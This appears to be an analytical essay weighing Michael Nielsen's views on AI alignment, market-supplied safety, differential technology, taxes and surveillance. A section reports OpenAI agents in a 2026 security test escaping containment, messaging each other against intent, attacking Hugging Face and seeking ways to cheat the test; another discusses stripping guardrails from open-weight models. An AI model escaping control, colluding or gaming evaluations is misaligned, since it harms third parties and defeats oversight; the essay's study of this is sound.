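Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they discussed numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general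 AI. Five times Christiano's upper estimate of four weeks is still less than five months.

Those estimates cover the whole ChatGPT release. In a footnote added later, partly in response to a comment by Nielsen, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He was judging his own career, and there is some evidence against his guess. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka, who believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, considered it commercially unviable.

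Nielsen is probably right that alignment work speeds up AI, but nobody in this exchange showed that the effect is large. In *Which Future?* he calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing" but gives no estimate of his own. He could reply that small effects add up, since every new generation of models needs new alignment techniques. But losing a few months matters only if people would have used them to reduce the risk, and Christiano points out that not much of that work was going on in 2018. To show that alignment research does more harm than good, Nielsen would have to compare the time lost with the safety gained, which he hasn't done.

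### Do aligned systems lead to unaligned ones?

Nielsen's second argument would hold even if alignment research didn't speed anything up. He says AI systems consist mostly of ideas, which other people can reuse. If he knows how to build a safe ASI, Vladimir Putin can build one too, with a very different notion of what "safe" means. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems with fewer restrictions. Nielsen thinks their job will be easier, because understanding the world is a clear goal, while guardrails depend on what a society agrees to forbid.

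People can also remove guardrails from a finished system. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group cheaply retrained a language model that anyone could download, making it far more helpful with dangerous biology. The group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models (the learned numbers that make them work) would spread such abilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. The experiment supports this for the model they tested, but the claim about more capable models is a forecast. The experiment also provides little evidence about models whose weights stay on a company's own servers, where the company can decide who retrains them and how.

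Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is a more durable safeguard, because it leaves much less for an attacker to recover. Most guardrails train a model not to share what it knows, so someone who retrains it only has to undo that training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data gives openly released language models safeguards that resist tampering, which is evidence against Nielsen's claim that guardrails are easy to remove.

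Nielsen is sceptical of filtering training data to make biological AI models safer. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. As intended, the model performed badly on those viruses, but the developers warned that further training might undo this. Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. So filtering can make misuse harder, but how much harder will depend on the model and on what data an attacker can get.

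Filtering would do less to contain an ASI. An ASI, by Nielsen's definition, learns rapidly, so it might work out what its developers had left out of its training data. Developers also can't filter out a recipe for ruin that nobody has discovered yet. *Deep Ignorance* therefore weakens his case about present models more than his case about ASI.

Nielsen mentions an exception to his argument. If one ASI, or the organisation controlling it, came to dominate the world, it could stop anyone else from building an unaligned rival. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, thinks this possibility undermines the essay. If a single ASI takes over, in Byrnes's words "alignment is the goal", because its aims would decide what happened to everyone.

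Nielsen replied that he had never said alignment wasn't a goal, only that it was a subsidiary one and likely to be well supplied. He thought alignment work had probably made a single dominant ASI arrive sooner, while also making that outcome less likely, and admitted that the issue was "genuinely very complicated". This doesn't really answer Byrnes, because in his scenario alignment would make the difference between a good future and a terrible one, however many people already work on it. Nielsen gives a better answer elsewhere in the postscript, where he says that such an organisation would have to rise to "totalitarian dominance". Whoever controlled the ASI would then have power over everyone else, even if the ASI were perfectly obedient.

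A commenter on a LessWrong repost of Nielsen's essay suggested giving an ASI the principle that it shouldn't develop technologies human institutions can't keep up with. People often foresee such dangers early, as they did with mirror-image bacteria, so an ASI should be able to foresee them too. The principle would make one system safer, but it wouldn't bind an ASI that somebody else built without it.

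Another commenter argued that the defences Nielsen favours only buy time, and that an aligned ASI would be the only stable solution. But they expected that solving technical alignment would in practice produce an ASI serving one government or corporation, and considered either outcome an existential risk. They preferred to develop AI in a decentralised way first and perhaps build an aligned ASI much later. This is close to Nielsen's position, except for the hope of a perfect ASI at the end.

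### Is there already enough of it?

Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies provide because it serves their short-term commercial interest. As companies grow, they hire more people to do it. He concludes that for someone choosing where to work, it "almost never makes sense" to do more of this work. He also suspects that alignment looks more important than it is because companies pay so many people to believe in it, though he accepts that the original arguments came from outsiders such as Bostrom.

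Nielsen's claim that alignment is well supplied treats very different kinds of research as one thing. It is convincing for work that makes chatbots polite and reliable, since customers notice when that work is missing. It is less convincing for work on failures that customers can't see. Christiano, for example, wants more research on questions whose answers human judges can't easily check, and on models whose answers leave out information they have. Companies do some of this work, but Nielsen offers no figures for how much they do or how much would be enough.

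Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose idea of deep atheism interested Nielsen, made the opposite choice in November 2025. He left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he still agrees with Nielsen on much. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He says no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and he supports "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or halt the most advanced AI. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety.

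Carlsmith differs from Nielsen over whether working inside a company can still help. He thinks companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and to support regulation. He also sees restraint largely as a way of gaining time, which is useful only if somebody uses it to learn how to make AI safe. Overall, he thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic in it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks some people in AI safety have been too careful about the risk of speeding up AI.

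One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", written by someone who had decided to work there anyway. That is unfair, because Carlsmith can consistently believe both that nobody should be building ASI and that somebody careful should be present while companies try. But he admits he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would badly hurt its business, and those may be the cases that matter most. He also says his salary, shares and colleagues could distort his views.

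Nielsen makes the same point about selection and incentives. Carlsmith is a partial counterexample, since he had published his main views on AI before he joined. As an employee, he has written *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, about holding back the kind of technology his employer sells. He is one philosopher with an unusual agreement about what he can publish, so his case doesn't tell us much about a whole workforce, but it shows that someone can work on alignment at a company and still want restraint.

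### Is losing control a special case?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also want development stopped, but for different reasons from Nielsen's. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a prominent statement of the loss-of-control argument. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the technology, and the institute's research leaders put its probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. A breakthrough in alignment would reassure Nielsen much less than it would them, because he also fears an obedient ASI.

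Nielsen thinks that whether people can control an ASI is not fundamental to whether it is dangerous or to how to prevent a disaster. A LessWrong commenter agreed about the danger but not about prevention. If people can control ASI, the commenter argued, companies and countries should concentrate on coordinating its development. If people can't control it, it may be better to pause, or to try to make ASI benevolent from the start. The commenter seems right, because Nielsen himself hopes that ASI will help defend people against new threats, which it could hardly do if nobody could trust it to follow instructions.

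Losing control of AI agents became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks, and most seem to have been looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

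The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the agents' activity. The details may therefore be wrong, but OpenAI's own report confirms the basic story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered that report on the day it came out.

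Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That is a personal impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring such things. More specifically, she worries that later agents might try harder to hide from people than these did. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, developers will also have to change what the agents try to do, which is an alignment problem.

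This counts against Nielsen's claim that alignment is well supplied, but it doesn't refute his view of the risk, because he has always found loss of control plausible and expected companies to build agents that pursue their own ends. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public disaster, and it still didn't have enough control over its own agents. Nielsen could answer that the company now has an even stronger reason to fix the problem. But the incident shows that the market can supply technical safety too late, and a more capable group of agents might do much more damage before anyone corrected the mistake.

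The investigation also suggests a way around the alignment dilemma. The work was technical, but it wasn't meant to improve a product, and the only funding from OpenAI was free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. People can follow Nielsen's advice to work on safety that the market neglects without giving up technical research.

### His change of mind about open source

Nielsen has moved in the other direction on open source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In 2023 he agreed that openness might spread power more fairly in the short term. But he wrote that the long-term problem was too much power in human hands, and that spreading it more widely would make things worse.

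In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen "somewhat reluctantly" supported open source versions of the most advanced models, because outsiders could test them more aggressively and openly. He complained that companies either test their own models or rely on outside groups that have limited access and want to stay on good terms with the companies. He also suggested openness, "tentatively and with low confidence", as one way to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, though he noted that it still favours people with technical skills.

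The METR report supports his complaint about testing. The investigators say they depend on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove information that wasn't public.

But openness fits badly with the rest of his argument. Esvelt's group, whose study Nielsen cites, warned about releasing weights, and in April 2025 he had himself pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly, seemed to have few or no guardrails against biological misuse. If aligned systems are unstable because people can strip out their guardrails, releasing the most powerful ones makes that easier. Outsiders can also test a model without everyone being able to download it. OpenAI gave the investigators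 more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while keeping the weights to itself. A legal right to that kind of access would address much of Nielsen's complaint at far less risk.

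## What would he do instead?

Nielsen would put more effort into non-market safety, which is safety that no company has a short-term commercial interest in providing. He set out his fullest programme in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* in December 2024, after what he describes as a personal crisis over whether to keep working in science. He asks why people have made some technologies so much safer than others and how they could do more of what worked, but he doesn't have a plan that would make ASI safe.

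### Two pictures of progress

He starts from two simple models that lead to opposite conclusions. In one, each advance in understanding gives individuals more power to do damage, until an ordinary person can destroy civilisation. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Nielsen asks how many people someone like him might kill with later technology.

In the other model, which he jokingly calls "Kumbaya", people's growing ability to cooperate more than makes up for their growing power. Laws, norms and institutions have kept the harm one person can do in practice roughly constant, even though the available tools have become far more dangerous. He suggests that Genghis Khan would be very surprised by how peacefully people live together now.

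Both models can be right, since destructive power and the supply of safety can rise together. Nielsen sees the safety record of the past few centuries as a tremendous achievement, and he complains that people who want to speed up AI treat that achievement as inevitable. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyday violence can fall while the worst possible event gets worse. After 1945, for example, deaths in war fell while the great powers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

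### A wider alignment problem

Nielsen therefore applies the term "alignment problem" to a whole civilisation. In *Which Future?*, he asks how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. It must solve this problem again with every powerful new technology. Even machines that had wiped out humanity would face it, because they would have to worry about their own successors.

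This includes technical alignment only by definition, which doesn't make any part of the problem easier. Nielsen admits that his version may sound like "abstract motherhood and apple pie". It is useful mainly because it draws attention to markets, laws and treaties as well as AI systems, and presents them as things people can redesign, much as he did with science funding.

### When do markets make things safe?

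Nielsen argues that companies supply safety well when their own customers suffer the harm quickly and can see what caused it. His main example is aviation. The de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952, and three broke up in the air within two years. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets.

In March 2026, Nielsen withdrew his claim about the Comet's square windows, but added that the crashes had still led de Havilland to strengthen the cabin, windows and other openings against metal fatigue. His argument holds, because it depends on the industry learning from visible disasters, not on the shape of the windows. A bigger weakness is that the market had a lot of help from the British government, which grounded the Comet in 1954 and found the fatigue in a government laboratory by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a tank of water.

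Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change would most improve safety. The deputy head said rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but unpopular with passengers. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong market demand for safety is in aviation. It also shows that the market stops supplying safety when customers don't want it.

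Refrigerators are a more mixed case. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These were much safer for the owner but slowly damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. No customer had much reason to pay for a solution, so governments had to force the change through the Montreal Protocol. It helped that DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. Those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. This fits Nielsen's view that the problem keeps coming back. But no AI company seems to be in DuPont's position, because nobody has a safe substitute for ASI ready to sell.

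Fire shows how much non-market safety can cost. In 2014, the United States spent $273.1 billion on protecting buildings from fire and lost another $55.4 billion to fires, according to the University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017). Together these came to 1.9% of GDP. The spending includes insurance, which doesn't prevent fires, and the figures leave out wildfires. The University at Buffalo puts the 1980 share at 7.6%, but it seems to have divided a cost in 2014 dollars by GDP in 1980 dollars. Corrected for inflation, the 1980 share was about 3%, so the burden has fallen, but by less than the university's figures suggest.

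Nielsen says people made fire safer by changing the world around it, with building codes, better materials and alarms, and not by putting guardrails on matches. This isn't quite true, since safety matches, which light only on a special surface, date from the nineteenth century, and the United States has required child-resistant lighters since 1994. But these measures mostly prevent accidents and do little to stop arson, which is closer to Nielsen's recipes for ruin because the harm is deliberate.

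He expects many harms from ASI to resemble the damage from CFCs more than plane crashes, because they will stay hidden for a long time and no single company will be responsible. That is plausible for dangerous knowledge that builds up across many models. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more like a plane crash. It had an obvious victim and a known culprit, so companies have stronger reasons to prevent a repeat.

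### Choosing what to speed up

If markets neglect some kinds of safety, people could try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development (DTD), which he defined as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, a vaccine would ideally exist before anyone could make the virus it protects against.

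It is hard to tell defensive technology from offensive technology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but might let a country launch a nuclear attack with less fear of retaliation. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack could kill millions, yet its purpose is to prevent war. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with ASI, or help companies and governments control those people. Geoengineering could limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. A vaccine can also be used as a weapon if one side withholds it from the other.

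Opinions about what counts as defensive also change. In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence especially worth promoting, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people would now regard work on ASI as DTD. But he is coming to think it "at least plausible" that using ASI for defence will be essential.

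Nielsen wonders whether DTD is well enough defined to be useful. The concept works for flame-retardant building materials, which clearly reduce risk. But it is least reliable for technologies that don't exist yet, which is where people need it most. He wants people with different views to keep checking whether each project still counts as DTD. That is sensible, but by the time they decide a project no longer counts, the knowledge it produced may already have spread.

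Nielsen is more hopeful than Bostrom about bans. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, and warned that a single breach of some bans could be fatal. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. This argument works well for most technologies, since a delay gives people time to prepare, but poorly for a dominant recipe for ruin, since a single breach would be enough to cause catastrophe.

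### Defence, decentralisation and coceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published a more upbeat version of these ideas in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that his 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his philosophy d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

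Bostrom's version of DTD involves slowing some technologies down, whereas Buterin mostly urges people to build technologies that favour defence. Buterin thinks places that are hard to invade tend to have freer governments, and gives Switzerland as an example. His advice also gives developers something to do. When the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him about the essay, it also promoted a startup programme called def/acc.

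Buterin asked in nine Twitter polls whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or delay it by ten years for everyone. He varied the group, and most respondents chose delay every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathises with the majority but points out that a cryptocurrency founder's followers are likely to distrust central control anyway.

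Nielsen calls Buterin's essay "a terrific vision", but thinks it relies too heavily on people's values and doesn't explain how to make safety profitable. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

Nielsen added his most serious objection a day later, that better defences don't stop anyone from discovering a recipe for ruin. But nobody can avoid a discovery without some idea of what research might lead to it. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Nielsen suggests it is easier to hold back whole paths of research than particular discoveries, and he calls this "a kind of metascience of safety". This is a promising link between his two main subjects, but he doesn't say which paths to close, and closing a whole path would also mean giving up its benefits.

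Coceleration is Nielsen's term for developing capabilities and safety together, provided safety stays sufficient. Accelerationists, he says, mostly deny or minimise the existential risk from ASI, while decelerationists take it seriously but see little hope except in stopping. Cocelerationists agree with decelerationists that the default outcome is probably very bad, but they also care about the good ASI could do and the harm excessive caution could do. By December 2024 Nielsen, who had been an instinctive decelerationist 18 months earlier, thought coceleration was at least worth developing as an alternative.

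In practice, coceleration is closer to stopping than it sounds. Nielsen thinks the world already has too little non-market safety, so by his own definition a cocelerationist should want capabilities to wait until safety catches up. In the June 2025 postscript, he includes a pause or slowdown among the things worth working on. Coceleration would still differ from stopping because development would resume once there was enough safety, but Nielsen doesn't say who would decide when that was.

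### A tax on danger

Nielsen suggests a Pigouvian tax on AI, which charges companies for the harm they do to outsiders so that they have a reason to care about it. In the textbook version, the tax on each unit equals the damage that one more unit does to other people, so a company expands only while the extra benefit covers the full cost.

Setting the rate is hard even for carbon dioxide, although people can measure emissions in tonnes. The Obama administration put the damage from a tonne at roughly $50, the first Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. Nielsen finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic presidents even more striking than the gap between the parties.

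The danger from AI is hard to measure. Suppose a system has some chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and we value each life at $10 million. The expected annual damage is that chance multiplied by $80 quadrillion. If the chance is one in a million, the tax should be $80 billion a year, which the largest companies might be able to afford. If it is one in 10,000, the tax should be $8 trillion a year, which would effectively be a ban. Nielsen refuses to give a probability of doom, but setting a tax on catastrophic danger requires a very similar estimate.

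He knows the tax would be hard to set, because a system can look safe while containing terrible dangers. It would also make harmless users pay for what dangerous ones do, though he thinks the harmless users bear some responsibility, because their money helps develop the next, more powerful system.

He suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as those on security vulnerabilities or misinformation. The tax on vulnerabilities looks more promising, because people can count security flaws and often estimate what they cost. Taxing misinformation would require officials to decide what is true, which fits badly with the liberal values he wants to preserve.

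### Surveillance as a last resort

A tax wouldn't deter a doomsday cult, but surveillance might reveal its plans in time. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes and still be compatible with liberal values. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", and his most detailed example is screening DNA orders.

A biologist can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. As of 2024, members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, made roughly 80% of this DNA. They had voluntarily agreed to check customers' identities and compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens. But people could easily evade the sequence checks, which looked for similarities to known threats. The companies also kept records of orders for at least eight years and didn't have to encrypt them, so anyone who stole the records could learn a lot about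 customers' research.

Nielsen describes three ways in which cryptography could help, some of which a project called SecureDNA had already built into a prototype:

- The customer's sequence is scrambled before screening, so that the screening service can look for matches without learning what the customer ordered.
- The company keeps an encrypted record of the order. If a new pandemic agent appeared, an independent authority could use a secret key, much like a search warrant, to check for a match and identify the customer.
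- The list of dangerous sequences stays secret, even when trusted experts update it, so that it can't serve as a shopping list for terrorists.

This would protect privacy much better than ordinary records, although the company making the DNA would still see the sequence. But "provably" is too strong a word, because cryptographers can prove who is able to learn what, under certain assumptions, but not that the people who hold the keys or write the list will behave well. Nielsen uses the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, to show that efforts at defence can create new dangers. The FBI concluded that an anthrax expert at a US army biodefence laboratory had carried them out.

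It would also be hard to extend the method to unknown threats. He imagines a nineteenth-century general who learns about the Manhattan Project. The general could tell from its size and secrecy that it was important, but wouldn't understand why anyone was putting uranium in centrifuges. People watching for an ASI's discoveries might be just as confused. DNA screening works partly because most orders pass through a few companies. A recipe that needed only a computer or common materials would have no such checkpoint, and watching for it might mean watching everyone.

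Many people tell Nielsen that surveillance on that scale always leads to tyranny. He replies that their objection can't apply to provably beneficial surveillance, because a tyrannical system wouldn't qualify. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that such a system is possible. Bostrom had raised constant worldwide surveillance as a possible response to a vulnerable world. Brewer (2022) weighs its costs and benefits in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* and concludes that it isn't a good idea as things stand, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

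Nielsen partly agrees. He calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort", and says a version run by existing institutions might be as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent. He wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knows how to do it. His case is much stronger for narrow systems such as DNA screening, which would be useful even if recipes for ruin don't exist.

### Imagining something better

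Nielsen also thinks people need better futures to aim for. He uses the word "hyper-entity" for an imagined future object, such as a city on Mars or a space elevator. People can come together around a hyper-entity long before it exists. He writes that some parties in San Francisco are attended by hundreds of people who have organised their lives around ASI, which is still imaginary. He asks what would happen if equally talented people put as much effort into, say, devices that detect germs and adjust the body's immune response.

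To encourage such ideas, he proposes a journal and a prize for papers that describe new possibilities in scientific detail, as Alan Turing did for machine intelligence. He also suggests an anti-prize for the most damaging invention, named after Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and CFCs. These would be cheap to try. But his best example of a successful hyper-entity is ASI, which he thinks may destroy us, so a prize would have to reward safety as well as imagination.

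Nielsen describes two broad futures. In the posthuman world, people create many new kinds of minds, which live alongside humans and gradually take over supplying safety. In the precautionary world, people radically slow down ASI, synthetic biology and other destabilising technologies. He at first preferred the precautionary world but came to see serious dangers in both, including the risk that a cautious society would stagnate and then collapse. He would choose the posthuman world if he trusted the organisations building it to put non-market safety first, but he doesn't. He admits that he has said much less about the precautionary world, so readers can't compare the two properly.

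### Which companies deserve help?

Nielsen advises safety researchers not to join a company building ASI unless it is already making major sacrifices for non-market safety. Promises of future sacrifices don't count. In 2024 he doubted that any leading company would meet this standard, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both broken early commitments. In June 2025 he added a second test of whether a person's work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere.

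Suppose the leading AI companies agreed to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would resemble coceleration, but it wouldn't pass Nielsen's test on its own, because the companies would be promising to accept limits later without sacrificing anything now. A company would come closer to passing if it held back a profitable model while its rivals carried on. And if the companies judged one another's safeguards, the agreement could give them even more power.

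The companies would also need a way to measure their models' ability. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be easy to calculate. But in 2024 Nielsen thought its link with ASI was speculative and poorly understood, though also "genuinely tantalizing". If the link were weak, a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous.
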